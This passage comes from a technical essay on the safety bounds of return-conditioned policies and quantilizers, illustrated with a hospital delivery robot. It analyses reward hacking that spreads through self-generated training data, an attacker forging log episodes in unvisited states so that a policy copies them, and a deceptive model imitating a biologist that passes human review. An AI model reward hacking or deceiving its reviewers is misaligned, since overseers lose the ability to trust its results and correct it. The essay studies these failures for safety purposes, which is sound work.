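The trouble comes from asking for an outcome that partly depends on luck. *Control as inference*, an older line of research, has the same problem. It treats good performance as an observed event and infers which actions would have led to it. If the environment is random, exact inference also changes the probabilities of its transitions. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) describes the resulting policy as optimistic, because it assumes a degree of control over the environment that is usually unrealistic. Rawat calls the optimism an artifact of exact inference. Researchers in that field avoid it by holding the real transition probabilities fixed and optimising only the policy.

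*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) proves that a return-conditioned policy reliably achieves a goal if and only if knowing that an episode reached the goal gives no information about how the environment responded along the way. Goals that specify a high return usually don't meet this condition.

The paper's simplest example has three actions, which the base policy takes equally often. One always returns 1, and the other two are gambles with negative average returns. Conditioning on a return of 1 produces a policy that takes one of the gambles a third of the time. That gamble averages −2.5, so the policy averages −0.17, although always taking the safe action would return 1. More data would not help, because the episodes that returned 1 include none of the gamble's losses.

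ESPER replaces the return with a label trained to be as free of luck as possible. One network sorts trajectories into clusters. A second network predicts the environment's next state using the cluster label as one of its inputs, and the first network is trained to make the label useless for that prediction. ESPER then computes the average return of each cluster and trains the policy to condition on that average.

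Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on the gambling task, on Connect Four against an opponent who makes rare mistakes, and on the puzzle game 2048, with scores scaled so that the best possible average is 1. ESPER scored 1.00, 0.99 and 0.81, while ordinary return conditioning scored −0.02, 0.80 and 0.57. They explain that the return-conditioned agent sometimes played Connect Four as if the opponent were about to make a mistake.

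*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar idea. Its policy conditions on a learned summary of the future. The summary must carry no information about rewards or next states beyond what the history and the action already reveal. If this requirement holds exactly and the policy has no learning error, new episodes have the same distribution as the logged episodes with that summary.

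Both papers are about improving returns, but Yang and colleagues' result also restores the cost bound. If a label z carries no information about luck, the environment's responses never change the estimated chance of z. Every fraction in the product formula is then 1, and no trajectory becomes more than 1/P(z) times as likely.

This doesn't make the robot any safer. A label that is free of luck must be equally common whether the lift works or not. One such label marks episodes in which the porter would go through intensive care if necessary. It covers every actual trip through intensive care, plus a random one in a thousand of the episodes with a working lift, so its probability is 0.001. A policy that conditions on it always delivers on time and goes through intensive care half the time, as before. But an operator who checks the limit at the start of the episode now gets the correct figure,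 1,000, instead of 2.

### Selecting again at every step

Factors can multiply through bad luck, and also when an operator makes a fresh selection at every step. Taylor showed this for quantilizers with two independent games. In each game, the player names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount. The base policy picks both numbers uniformly at random.

A quantilizer that keeps the top 12.5% in each game separately names two numbers above 0.875. The base policy does that one time in 64, so if all the harm comes from such pairs, the expected cost grows 64-fold. A quantilizer that instead keeps the top 12.5% of pairs, ranked by their total, picks at random from those that add up to at least 1.5, so the expected cost can grow at most eightfold. It also earns less, averaging about 1.67 per pair, compared with 1.875 when each game is handled separately.

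A return-conditioned policy behaves like the joint selection if it is conditioned on a total of at least 1.5 and subtracts its first number from the target. If the first number is 0.6, it was 0.8 times as likely as under the base policy, and the second must be at least 0.9, which makes it 10 times as likely. If the first number is 1, the factors are 4 and 2. The product is 8 in both cases because the game itself adds no randomness.

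In random environments, this makes the target harder to choose. Asking at each step for the top 10% of returns from the current state raises the probability of any action by at most a factor of 10, even after bad luck. At the broken lift, where almost every outcome is a late delivery, a quantilizer with this target would go through intensive care at most 1% of the time. But over ten such decisions, the probability of a harmful combination of actions can grow by a factor of up to 10^10. Subtracting rewards from a fixed target avoids this compounding, but a single decision after bad luck, such as the one at the broken lift, can then exceed the factor of 10.

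Exponential weighting of returns raises the same question of how to turn a rule for whole episodes into a choice at each step. In an appendix to *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Marks reports Ben Edelman's suggestion that, at each step, the policy weight every action by the expected value of exp(total reward) after taking it. Marks wasn't sure that a generative model could estimate this quantity without extra machinery. Even with perfect estimates, these choices would reproduce the rule for whole episodes only in a deterministic environment, because the policy can't control the transitions.

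#### Costs that add up

The factor of 64 in Taylor's games requires harm that comes from the two choices together. If the total cost is the sum of the two choices' costs, separate selection is no worse than joint selection. Each choice costs at most 8 times what it does under the base policy, so the total does too. The same argument applies to any number of independent games.

Whether costs add up depends on the environment, and Taylor gives an example in which assuming that they do would be disastrous. A trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and the base policy chooses each with probability one half. Unknown to the designer, another computer records each trade as a bit, 0 for buying and 1 for selling, and after a million trades it runs the file as a program. If the bits happen to encode a dangerous AI, the other computer will start it.

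No single trade is more than twice as likely as under the base policy, but if all million trades follow a fixed pattern, the likelihood ratio of the sequence is 2^1,000,000. A designer who assumed that costs add up would overlook this and conclude that this trader is at most twice as dangerous as one who flips coins.

Taylor thought separate quantilization was usually safe, and doesn't claim that it would produce such a sequence. The example shows that a limit on additive costs alone doesn't rule out disasters of this kind. Taylor left open whether some intermediate limit would allow separate selection and still exclude the trader.

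### Capping the time spent in each state

A robot's choice of corridor affects where it is a minute later, whereas choices in independent games don't affect later games. A policy can therefore raise the total cost by steering towards states where harm is more likely, as well as by acting differently once it is there.

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilizers to this case, using *Markov decision processes*, the standard model in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Each state has an unknown, non-negative penalty. The total cost is the average of these penalties over the episode, with later steps usually counting for less, and the base policy's expected cost is again at most 1. Kosoy then looks for the policy with the best guaranteed value of

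average reward − η × cost

where η is a number that sets how heavily the cost weighs.

The guarantee has to hold for every possible set of penalties, so it depends on the worst one. Let Z(s) be the share of time, counted in the same weighted way, that a policy spends in state s. The worst case places the entire penalty on the state where this share has grown by the largest factor, and makes it just large enough that the base policy's expected cost is 1. The guaranteed value is therefore

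average reward − η × (largest value of Z(s) under the new policy / Z(s) under the base policy)

A ratio of time spent in states has replaced the likelihood ratio of actions. Kosoy calls the policy that maximises this value *quantilal*. It takes only the current state and the time as input, or only the state under geometric discounting, where each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before. It generally has to randomise, whereas a policy that only maximises reward never needs to. Which policy is quantilal also depends on where episodes start, since this affects how much time the base policy spends in each state.

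A closely related version maximises reward under a fixed cap on the ratio. With a cap of 2, the robot can be in intensive care at most twice as often as the porters were. When it meets a broken lift, it can therefore take the dangerous route only 0.2% of the time, and it delivers 50.1% of parcels on time, barely more than the porters' 50.05%. Exact conditioning delivered 100% on time because nothing enforced the limit of 2 that its operator had calculated.

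In a deterministic environment, the exact conditional policy respects a cap of this kind automatically. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* gives a formula showing that its time in each state is multiplied by P(E | s)/p, which can't exceed 1/p. In a random environment, an operator would have to compute the quantilal policy. Kosoy gives an algorithm for this whose running time grows polynomially with the number of states, but it requires the transition probabilities in advance. A return-conditioned policy normally learns from a log without estimating those probabilities.

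The protection also depends on what counts as a state. If the trading program's state is only the current share price, the cap doesn't limit patterns in its trades. If the state includes every trade so far, the cap applies to each complete sequence, and a trader that always made the same million trades would far exceed the cap. But there would then be 2^1,000,000 possible final states, too many for any computer to run even an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states.

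## Estimating how safe the demonstration data are

Every limit so far is a multiple of the base cost, so applying one requires an estimate of that cost. For the hospital robot, the natural source is the log of the porters' shifts. Suppose reviewers watch recordings of 10,000 shifts and find that no patient came to harm. This seems to be strong evidence that the porters are safe, but it supports a much weaker guarantee for the robot, because asking for a high score can raise the expected cost by a factor of 1/p.

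### What a clean log proves

If harm occurs at a rate b per episode and episodes are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in n episodes is (1 − b)^n. This falls to 5% when b is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation, called the rule of three, gives a 95% upper limit of 0.0003 on the harm rate after 10,000 episodes without harm. If the rate were higher, the chance of seeing no harm in that many episodes would be less than 5%.

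If the operator asks for a return in the top 1%, the factor is 100, so the limit on the harm rate rises to 0.03, or three shifts in a hundred. The reviewers could have reached the same limit by checking only the top 1% and skipping the other 9,900 recordings. Those 100 episodes are all clean, so the rule of three gives 3/100. The two figures always agree, because a target of probability p selects pn episodes, and 3/(pn) equals 3/n times 1/p.

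If the log is the only evidence, the 1/p bound adds nothing to a review of the selected episodes. A review of the whole log would, however, cover any target the operator might choose later. In a random environment, even the selected episodes can mislead reviewers. In the broken-lift example, a sample of 100 successful deliveries has about a 90% chance of including no trip through intensive care, yet the conditional policy takes that route on half its deliveries. Reviewers would have to count porters' decisions at broken lifts separately. Counts of whole episodes apply to new episodes only in a deterministic environment, which the examples below assume.

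Reviewers also miss some harm. If they recognise one harmful episode in five, 10,000 clean reviews limit the rate to 0.0015, and the limit for the top 1% becomes 0.15. Missed harm is normal when costs are hidden, because the bound is supposed to cover harms that nobody thought to write down, and those aren't on the reviewers' checklist either. Harm may also come in clusters. If a worn wheel makes the robot dangerous for a week at a time, 10,000 shifts spread over 50 weeks are closer to 50 observations than to 10,000. The limit is then about 0.06 before any conditioning, and there is no useful limit for the top 1%.

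A rate of harm is also not yet a cost. In the comments on *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a reader noted that the guarantee relies on the hidden cost of each action having an upper bound, and Jermyn was sceptical that useful bounds exist. Strictly, the 1/p bound needs only a finite average. But no log can show that the average is small unless something limits the worst case. If the worst accident costs 10 million units, a rate of 0.0003 still allows a base cost of 3,000. (The k in Carey's guarantee is an average as well, so estimating it raises the same difficulty.)

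### Evidence from outside the log

The bound becomes useful when we have evidence about the demonstrators that the selected episodes can't supply. Suppose porters at other hospitals have steered the same robot for a million shifts. Nobody kept scores, so those shifts are useless for training, but the incident books record no injuries to patients. The rule of three now gives an upper limit of 0.000003 on the injury rate, and the limit for the top 1% is 0.0003, a hundred times lower than before. This works only if the other porters behave like the ones in the log and their hospitals record what goes wrong.

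Knowing why people avoid a harm can be better evidence that the data are safe than counting how often the harm occurs. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* gives the example of human operators who never knock over vases because they know that people dislike broken vases. A model trained on their behaviour is unlikely to break vases whatever the score rewards, since the data reflect a preference that the score omits. Marks thinks the approach suits only tasks where people can demonstrate a safe baseline, even an incompetent one. Tending a kitchen, writing economics papers and running a company plausibly qualify, but managing a smart power grid is more doubtful. Training from human feedback requires only that people can judge the result.

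A motive that keeps porters careful on an average shift may not have kept them careful on their fastest shifts, which are the ones the policy imitates. If it didn't, the average rate of harm is a poor estimate of the rate on those shifts.

### Harm that raises the score

By Bayes' rule, the share of harmful episodes among those that reach the target is

P(harm | E) = P(harm) × P(E | harm) / P(E)

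The actual multiplier is therefore P(E | harm) / P(E), which was 14 for the telephone salespeople's lies.

Suppose a few porters have discovered that they can stop the clock and collect the point by scanning a parcel outside the ward and leaving it in the corridor. They did this on 100 of the 10,000 shifts, which therefore have the 100 highest scores. The middle column below gives the share of cheating shifts among those that reach each target. The last two columns give the share if cheating were unrelated to the score, or if it made a shift ten times less likely to reach the target.

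| Target | Limit, 1/p | Cheats have the top scores | No connection | Cheats rarely score well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 2 | 2% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Top 10% | 10 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Top 5% | 20 | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Top 1% | 100 | 100% | 1% | 0.1% |

Moving the target from the top 5% of shifts to the top 1% turns a policy that cheats on a fifth of its shifts into one that always cheats. An operator could not predict this from the 1% base rate alone. A reviewer who watches 100 random shifts has a 37% chance of seeing no cheating, but all of the 100 highest-scoring shifts include it, so reviewers with limited time should start with those.

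If reviewers find some harm, they can estimate the multiplier by dividing the harmful share of the selected episodes by the harmful share of the whole log. If they find none, the designer has to argue from how the task works. A breakage that forces the robot to stop loses points, so the highest-scoring shifts should contain fewer of these breakages than average. Rushing past patients and fooling the scanner both gain points, and a bonus for high scores would have given the porters a reason to do both.

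With several kinds of harm, the multiplier for total cost is the average of their multipliers, weighted by each kind's share of the base cost. If half the base cost comes from breakages with a multiplier of 0.1 and half from cheating with a multiplier of 100, the total cost grows about 50-fold. Evidence that most accidents slow the robot down is therefore only partly reassuring.

### Mixed and tampered logs

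Many logs combine several sources, and the base policy is then a mixture of them. A source that supplied a share w of the episodes makes up this share of the ones that reach the target:

w × P(E | source) / P(E)

Suppose porters drove 95% of the shifts and an old autopilot drove the rest. The porters reached the target on 5% of their shifts and the autopilot on 40%. The event probability is then 0.0675, and the autopilot accounts for about 30% of the successful shifts. A hospital that vetted only its porters has vetted about 70% of what the policy will imitate. The autopilot's share can reach 100% in particular states. If it did all the night driving, the base policy at night is the autopilot's policy, however small its share of the whole log.

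An attacker who can write to the log chooses the returns as well as the actions. Ten forged shifts with top scores make up only 0.1% of a log of 10,000, but 10% of the top 1%. The attacker can do better by placing the forgeries in a state that no porter ever met, such as a corridor with a particular sign on the wall. Every recorded action in that state is then the attacker's, and every forged shift reaches the target, so p is 1 and the limit, 1/p, is also 1. The conditional policy copies the attacker's actions there and still satisfies the bound at its strictest. The bound only compares the policy with whatever produced the data, so it can't be used to detect bad data.

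### Jermyn's argument that power costs safety

Jermyn asked whether selection is worth doing even with decent data. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, the base distribution comes from a language model trained on human text. A prompt describes a good person who wants to accomplish some task, and the model writes out what that person would do. The simplest way to quantilize is to draw N such answers and keep the best. (This respects the limit for q = 1/N. The best answer can be a particular one only if at least one draw produced it, and the chance of that is at most N times its base probability.)

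With a single draw, the model is about as safe and as capable as a random good person, who is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve quantum chemistry. Selecting from more answers makes both more likely. The selection first favours an able biologist, then the same biologist having the best insight of a lifetime, then biologists more capable than any who probably exist. Jermyn worried that more powerful people can do more damage, for example by inventing something useful that also makes engineered pandemics easier. He also worried that if the selection favours sufficiently unlikely authors, the model may start to imitate something that isn't human, such as a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist.

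Jermyn concluded that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to about the extent that it is more powerful. A thousand draws also take a thousand times as much compute as one, but provide only about ten bits of selection, since 2^10 is roughly 1,000. A bigger model trained for longer might reach the same ability with less compute.

A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that aren't generative models, when the training data are actually safe and success doesn't require much filtering. They were never meant to make generative models themselves safer. The commenter expected the purely statistical trade-off between safety and filtering to be fairly unimportant, and worried more about training data that were unsafe from the start. To save computation, a developer could perhaps filter the answers once and train a second model on them.

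Let u be the base probability of a useful answer and b that of a harmful one. To get a useful answer most of the time, the operator needs 1/q to be roughly 1/u, so the upper bound on the probability of harm is about b/u. Jermyn's trade-off depends on u, which is tiny for problems that people almost never solve, while the commenter is concerned with b. If u is one in a thousand, the outcome depends mostly on the data. The bound is then one in a million if b is one in a billion, but one in ten if b is one in ten thousand. If u is one in a billion, hardly any data are good enough. The commenter explicitly assumes light filtering, so the reply doesn't answer Jermyn on the hardest problems, where a superhuman assistant would be most valuable.

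Filtering can be heavy even when only one answer is sampled. If the prompt itself counts as the selected event, as in RyanCarey's note on GPT-3, then 1/p is already enormous for Jermyn's "good person" prompt. Even if the training text as a whole is known to be safe, the bound therefore gives almost no assurance about text that follows a particular long prompt.

Most prompts raise the rate of harm much less than this suggests, because the multiplier is P(prompt | harm) / P(prompt). A long request for a cake recipe is extremely rare, but it is no more common before harmful text than before other text. A developer can also treat the prompted model as the base policy and measure its harm directly. If reviewers read 10,000 answers to the prompt and find them all harmless, the rule of three limits the rate of harm to 0.0003, and keeping the best of ten answers raises the limit to 0.003. The prompt's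 rarity doesn't affect these limits, because the answers were sampled with the prompt already in place. But the developer needs a fresh sample for each kind of prompt, and the model may be imitating a deceiver whose answers look harmless to the reviewers.

### Data the policy generates itself

A policy that imitates people can't do much better than the best of them. In *Online Decision Transformer*, Zheng, Zhang and Grover (2022) proposed training a policy on a fixed log, then letting it act in its environment and training it further on its own episodes. The further training changes the base policy, so a safety review of the original demonstrators gradually goes out of date.

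Training on the policy's own samples isn't enough to cause this change. Commenting on Marks's post, Tomek Korbak, now a research scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, pointed out that if the model also generated the environment's responses and rewards, training on whole episodes would change nothing on average. A model is already the best fit to its own samples, so the updates cancel out. New behaviour becomes established because its score comes from the real environment.

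Zheng and colleagues add a term to the training objective that favours entropy, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability across actions. This pushes the policy to try actions that the demonstrators avoided. Marks noted that the more closely the model fits human behaviour, the safer it should be, but the less it will explore. If the policy explores even once by taking an action that no demonstrator ever took, it breaks any bound relative to the demonstrators.

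#### One hack among 10,000 episodes

Marks expected new behaviour to spread slowly, giving people time to step in, because it would be unusual under the model for many rounds. A commenter disagreed, and the two argued over the memory of 10,000 episodes, in one of which the agent cheated.

The commenter's main argument was that such an agent learns how its environment works and doesn't need to build up a habit by repetition. Psychologists test this difference in rats by moving the food in a T-shaped maze. A rat that has learned the layout goes to the new place on its next run, while a rat running on habit keeps returning to the old one for a while. By analogy, the agent could switch strategy after a single lucky hack. The commenter added that larger models do more implicit planning, and that a model trained on language might not have to stumble on the hack, because somebody could tell it about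 the hack.

Marks replied that the commenter had misunderstood the training. An agent that tried to maximise its chance of getting the requested return might well switch at once. The Online Decision Transformer instead learns to imitate past episodes that earned that return. If it plans internally, it should plan behaviour typical of that return. It also trains on stored episodes, which the commenter had assumed it did not.

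The commenter doubted that an agent that had just discovered an enormous reward would hold back, and objected that "For safety, 'probably' isn't much of a property." Marks answered that "probably" expressed doubt about whether the argument was sound, not a prediction that hacking would take over in some fraction of runs.

Marks is right that the training objective favours hacking in 1 episode out of 500, though a trained network may not match that rate. But "slowly" is optimistic even with no learning error. Suppose the hack always earns a top-5% score and the policy's own episodes replace the entire memory after each round. The hack's share then grows twentyfold per round, from 0.0001 to 0.002, 0.04 and 0.8. At 0.8, hacks more than fill the top 5%, so the next policy hacks in every episode.

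As a safeguard, Marks suggested drawing a fixed proportion of the training episodes, such as half, from the original human data. The table shows the policy's hacking rate if the human episodes contain no hacks.

| Round | No human data kept | Half human data | 95% human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 4% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 0.2% |

Keeping half the human data makes almost no difference by the fourth round. If f is the share of self-generated episodes, the hack grows by a factor of f/p per round, which is still 10 when f is 50% and p is 5%. The growth stops only if f is no larger than p, so an operator who asks for the top 5% must keep at least 95% human data. That would also slow the spread of every useful discovery that scores as well as the hack.

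Replacing the memory in small steps doesn't help either. If each update swaps a random 1% of the memory for new episodes and fully retrains the policy, the hack's share grows by about 19% per update. On average, it fills the top 5% after about 36 updates, or 3,600 new episodes. Full replacement takes more than 20,000 episodes to reach that point, because the policy retrains less often and the growth compounds fewer times.

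People have a chance to intervene if they review the top-ranked episodes. After the first full round, about 20 of the 10,000 new episodes are hacks, and all of them are in the top 500. A reviewer who reads 75 of those 500 has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one hack. A reviewer who reads at random from the whole memory would need to read about 1,500 episodes for the same chance. Marks hoped that negative feedback on early attempts would keep a bad strategy from looking normal, and proposed testing how abruptly such strategies appear. In one proposed experiment, an agent learns from people to water tomatoes in a simple grid world, where it can also earn reward by putting a bucket on its head. The experimenters would watch whether the agent first wears the bucket for parts of an episode or adopts it all at once.

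Marks also suggested the idea in the comments on Jermyn's post, as a way to get past the limits of human ability. The operator would keep asking for a pretty good biologist rather than the world's best, and the model's standard of "pretty good" would rise as its own work joined the data. Jermyn thought gradual improvement was at least better than asking directly for a superhuman model, but found it plausible that a continuous path leads from the median human to something very dangerous.

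The 1/p bound is no tighter when selection is gradual. Ten rounds of selecting the top half can increase harm up to 1,024-fold, about as much as selecting the top 0.1% once. But with gradual selection, reviewers can measure the base cost again between rounds. If they read 1,000 random episodes from the latest round and find no harm, the rate of harm in that round is at most about 0.003. Selecting the top half again can at most double that to about 0.006, however many rounds came before. Reviewers can only catch harms they recognise, so the work of Jermyn's deceptive AI posing as a biologist would pass each review.

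## What the training loss guarantees about the learned policy

Safe demonstration data protect a developer only if the developer runs the exact conditional policy. In practice, developers run a learned policy, which only the training loss keeps close to the exact one. Training lowers the average log likelihood ratio between the two policies, but the cost bound requires an upper bound on the likelihood ratio for every action.

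### What a small average leaves open at a rare return

Let KL(g) be the KL divergence from the exact conditional policy to the learned policy when both receive the return g. In a single state, the amount by which the training loss exceeds its minimum is

L = Σ P(g | s) × KL(g)

with the sum running over returns. No term is negative, so no single term can exceed L. For a return with probability α, this gives

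KL(g) ≤ L / α

The divergence reaches this ceiling if the network fits every other return perfectly and makes all its errors at the requested one. Errors tend to be concentrated at high returns, where examples are scarce. *Rebalancing Return Coverage for Conditional Sequence Modeling in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Chen and colleagues) attributes poor performance at high targets to this shortage.

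Suppose L is 0.001 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), the operator requests a return with probability 0.01, and the demonstrators cause harm in one decision out of a million. Exact conditioning can raise the rate of harm to 0.0001 at most. The loss, however, allows a divergence of 0.1 nats at the target. To see what that permits, sort the actions into harmful and harmless, which can only lower the divergence. If the exact policy does harm with probability h and the learned policy with probability x, then

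h × log(h/x) + (1 − h) × log((1 − h)/(1 − x)) ≤ 0.1

With h at 0.0001, x can be as high as 0.096, which is 960 times the limit under exact conditioning and 96,000 times the demonstrators' own rate. Pinsker's inequality, a cruder standard tool, limits the difference between two distributions in the probability of any event to √(KL/2), which gives a ceiling of 0.22 for x.

The table repeats the calculation for other targets, with the same loss and the same base rate.

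| Probability of the target | Limit under exact conditioning | Largest KL at the target | Harm the loss still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.000002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.096 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.64 |

Even at a modest target that half the episodes reach, the loss allows a thousand times more harm than exact conditioning does. At the 1% target, L would have to be below about 0.0000003, roughly 3,000 times smaller than in the example, to guarantee no more than double the exact limit.

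These figures are upper bounds. A network with the same loss might do no harm at all, so we can't tell from the loss alone whether a network is harmful.

A developer can't usually read L off a training curve either. The curve shows L plus the unpredictability of the demonstrators' choices. For the robot's last parcel, even the exact conditional policy has a loss of 0.297 nats, because knowing whether a delivery was on time doesn't determine which route the porter took. A learned policy with L at 0.001 has a loss of 0.298. With a real log, nobody knows the exact policy's loss, so nobody can subtract it to find L. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that for language models, the divergence depends on the true distribution of the data, which the developer has only sampled.

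### Why added probability costs so little

Each term of the training loss is the negative log probability of an action that someone took. If no porter drove through the kitchen, no term contains the network's probability for the kitchen. That probability affects the loss only by leaving less for the routes that porters did use. When a network gives probability x to an action the exact policy never takes, and shrinks all the others in proportion, the divergence is −log(1 − x), which is close to x when x is small. A 5% chance of driving through the kitchen gives a divergence of 0.051 nats.

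The training loss penalizes underestimating an action's probability much more than overestimating it. Predicting 0.05 for an action whose true probability is 0.0001 adds 0.051 nats to the expected loss, while predicting 0.0001 for an action whose true probability is 0.05 adds 0.262. Predicting zero for the latter makes the expected loss infinite, since the log will sooner or later contain that action.

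This asymmetry suits the purpose that Chen, Huang and colleagues have in mind. They study language models from which a developer draws N answers and keeps the best, which works only if the model gives good answers enough probability. Their *coverage profile* is the chance that an answer drawn from the true distribution is one the model makes at least N times too rare. The KL divergence is the mean of the log ratio between the two distributions, and the coverage profile describes its tail. They prove that

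share of answers made N times too rare ≤ KL / log(N/e)

for any N of at least e. With a divergence of 0.1, the share is at most 2.8% for N = 100 and 1.2% for N = 10,000. Overweighted actions have no similar decline. At the same divergence, a learned policy can put roughly a tenth of its probability on actions that it makes 100 times too common, or 10,000 times, or on actions that the exact policy never takes.

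The paper's main theorem is encouraging for capabilities because it shows that training on next-word prediction can achieve good coverage even where the divergence is large. In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the divergence grew with text length while coverage did not worsen. But the paper describes the argument as fundamentally one-sided. It limits how much probability the model is missing relative to the training data, whereas a safety argument needs a limit on how much it adds.

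A policy can also have a very high loss and still be safe. In one of the paper's examples, a learner estimates how often a coin lands heads by counting. If heads is very rare, the sample may contain none, and the learner then estimates its probability as zero. This makes the divergence infinite, even though the estimate is off by only a tiny amount. If heads stands for the harmful action, the learned policy never takes it. Neural networks rarely estimate a probability of exactly zero, because the usual output layer exponentiates scores to turn them into probabilities, which keeps every probability above zero.

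### Nothing ties one return to another

Averaged over returns, the exact conditional policies give back the base policy:

Σ P(g | s) × π(a | s, g) = β(a | s)

Conditioning divides each action's fixed total probability among the returns. No single return's share can exceed that total, which is another way of stating the 1/p limit.

A network treats the return as one more input, and nothing in its architecture forces its harm probabilities at different returns to average to the demonstrators' rate. In the worked example, the learned policy does harm 9.6% of the time at the target return. Even if it does none at any other return, its average over returns is 0.00096, nearly a thousand times the demonstrators' rate. A base policy trained on the same log without the return token might correctly put the probability of harm at one in a million, in which case the two networks would imply very different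 rates of harm for the same demonstrators.

The loss loosely limits how far the mixture of the conditional policies can be from the base policy. Mixing policies can't increase the average KL divergence, so the KL divergence between the mixture and the base policy is at most L. But when L is 0.001 nats, the mixture can still do harm about once in a thousand decisions.

If the log doesn't contain a return, α is zero and L/α is infinite, so we need experiments to find out whether the network ignores a request for that return or extrapolates.

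### A theorem about lost return

The best-known guarantee for learned policies comes from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, whose second theorem compares the learned policy with the exact conditional policy over an episode of H steps. Let f(s) be the return that the operator requests in state s. The theorem has two assumptions:

- **Occupancy.** The exact conditional policy visits no state more than C times as often as the base policy does.
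- **Return coverage.** In every state, the requested return f(s) has a probability of at least α under the base policy.

With rewards between 0 and 1, the learned policy's average return then falls short of the exact conditional policy's by at most

(C/α) × H² × √(2L)

where L is now also an average over the states that the base policy visits.

Each of these factors comes from a separate step of the proof. The gap in return is at most H times the difference between the two policies' distributions over states and actions. A wrong action changes which states come later, which adds another factor of H. The loss averages over the demonstrators' states, so moving to the conditional policy's states adds a factor of C, and moving from all returns to the requested one adds a factor of 1/α. The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality, which bounds differences in probability in terms of divergences.

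With α = 0.1, L = 0.001 and C at its smallest possible value, 1, the formula allows a shortfall of about 45 points over the robot's ten deliveries, although the robot can lose at most 10. Applying Pinsker's inequality before changing the averages puts C/α under the square root and reduces the allowed shortfall to 14 points, still above that maximum. To guarantee a loss of no more than one point, the original formula requires an L of 0.0000005.

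The assumptions also fail badly in the broken-lift example. Trips through intensive care rise a thousandfold, so C is at least 1,000. Since the chance of an on-time delivery is 0.001, 1/α is also at least 1,000. The product of C and 1/α, which multiplies the error, is therefore at least a million.

The theorem also applies to hidden cost, because its proof only requires rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and so works equally well for a harm that can't exceed 1 per step. The expected harm of the learned policy is then at most that of the exact conditional policy plus the same error term. The 1/p bound is a multiple of the base cost, so it shrinks when the demonstrators are more careful, but the error term doesn't. If the porters hurt someone once in a million shifts, an error term of even 0.01 harms per shift is 10,000 times their rate of harm.

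#### How much data it takes

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also use the theorem to bound the return gap in terms of the number of recorded episodes, N. For a finite set of candidate policies, the part of L that comes from limited data shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. The return gap depends on the square root of L, so the part of the gap caused by limited data shrinks at least as fast as 1/N^(1/4). At that rate, cutting this part to a tenth takes 10,000 times as much data. More data does not reduce the rest of the error, which comes from the distance between the exact conditional policy and the best policy the network can represent.

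The result also assumes that the log probabilities of any two actions differ by no more than some number c. Every candidate policy therefore gives each action at least e^(−c) times the probability of any other, so no action can have zero probability. For a policy to give a harmful action a probability of one in a million when another action is nearly certain, c must be about 14. The bound on the error grows with the square root of c.

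Coverage can shrink exponentially with episode length. In the four-state environment described earlier, any target that favours the better first action has probability at most 10^(−H/2). Lowering the target doesn't help, because a total of k points (for k below H/2) is 2.5^k times as likely after the worse first action. For k = 5, that is a factor of about 98. With 20 steps, a loss of a billionth of a nat would allow a divergence of 10 nats at a useful target. Learning the better action takes on the order of 10^(H/2) episodes.

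The same problem occurred with real networks in a simulation by Brandfonbrener's group. A point moved around a plane, and the training data came from a random walk. The reward was +1 for each step in a central goal region and −1 for each step in a ring around it, so almost no recorded episode had a positive total. Return-conditioned networks never learned to achieve a positive total, but they did well when the reward instead rose smoothly towards the goal.

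#### What later analyses add

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, keep both assumptions and arrive at the same fourth-root rate, which they think reflects a weakness in the analysis rather than a real limit on learning. At each step, their policy is conditioned on the best return that the data contain from the current state. In random environments that return has to be estimated, so they also assume that changing the requested return by some amount changes the probability of any set of actions by at most γ times that amount. Plentiful data at one return therefore also restrict the policy at nearby returns, but the assumption limits differences in probability, not ratios. With γ at 0.05, policies for returns one point apart can differ by 0.05 in their probability of harm, which is 50,000 times a base rate of one in a million.

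Bai and colleagues add a second coverage term, for the returns a policy encounters while running as well as the expert-level return it aims for. Their bound also contains a constant that doesn't shrink with more data. Their remedy gives expert episodes more weight in training. If these make up 1% of the log and count ten times as much as the others, their share of the loss rises to about 9%. The same average loss of 0.001 nats then limits the divergence at the target to about 0.011 instead of 0.1. If the weight depends only on the return, the exact conditional policy for a single decision stays the same, so the reweighting has little downside. However, a harm rate of around 1% is still within the ceiling.

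*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) proves a faster rate for policies that receive two targets, one for reward and one for a safety cost that the log records. In nearly deterministic environments, and with enough data, the gap between target and result consists of a small bias and a random error that shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes. The proof also requires the network's parameter estimates to behave like those of a regular statistical model, which is a strong assumption for a large network. In the paper's tests on nine simulated robot tasks, a standard policy of this kind exceeded its cost limit in two, once by a factor of 2.2, although it had received that limit as its target. These overruns were visible because the log recorded the cost. With a hidden cost, there would be no target to compare the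 result against.

### Situations the demonstrators never met

The occupancy assumption excludes any state that the demonstrators never visited. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) analyses what can happen in such states when an agent is trained by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the fine-tuning method mentioned earlier. The penalty keeps the agent close to a model that imitates people, and is meant to stop it from doing things people would not do.

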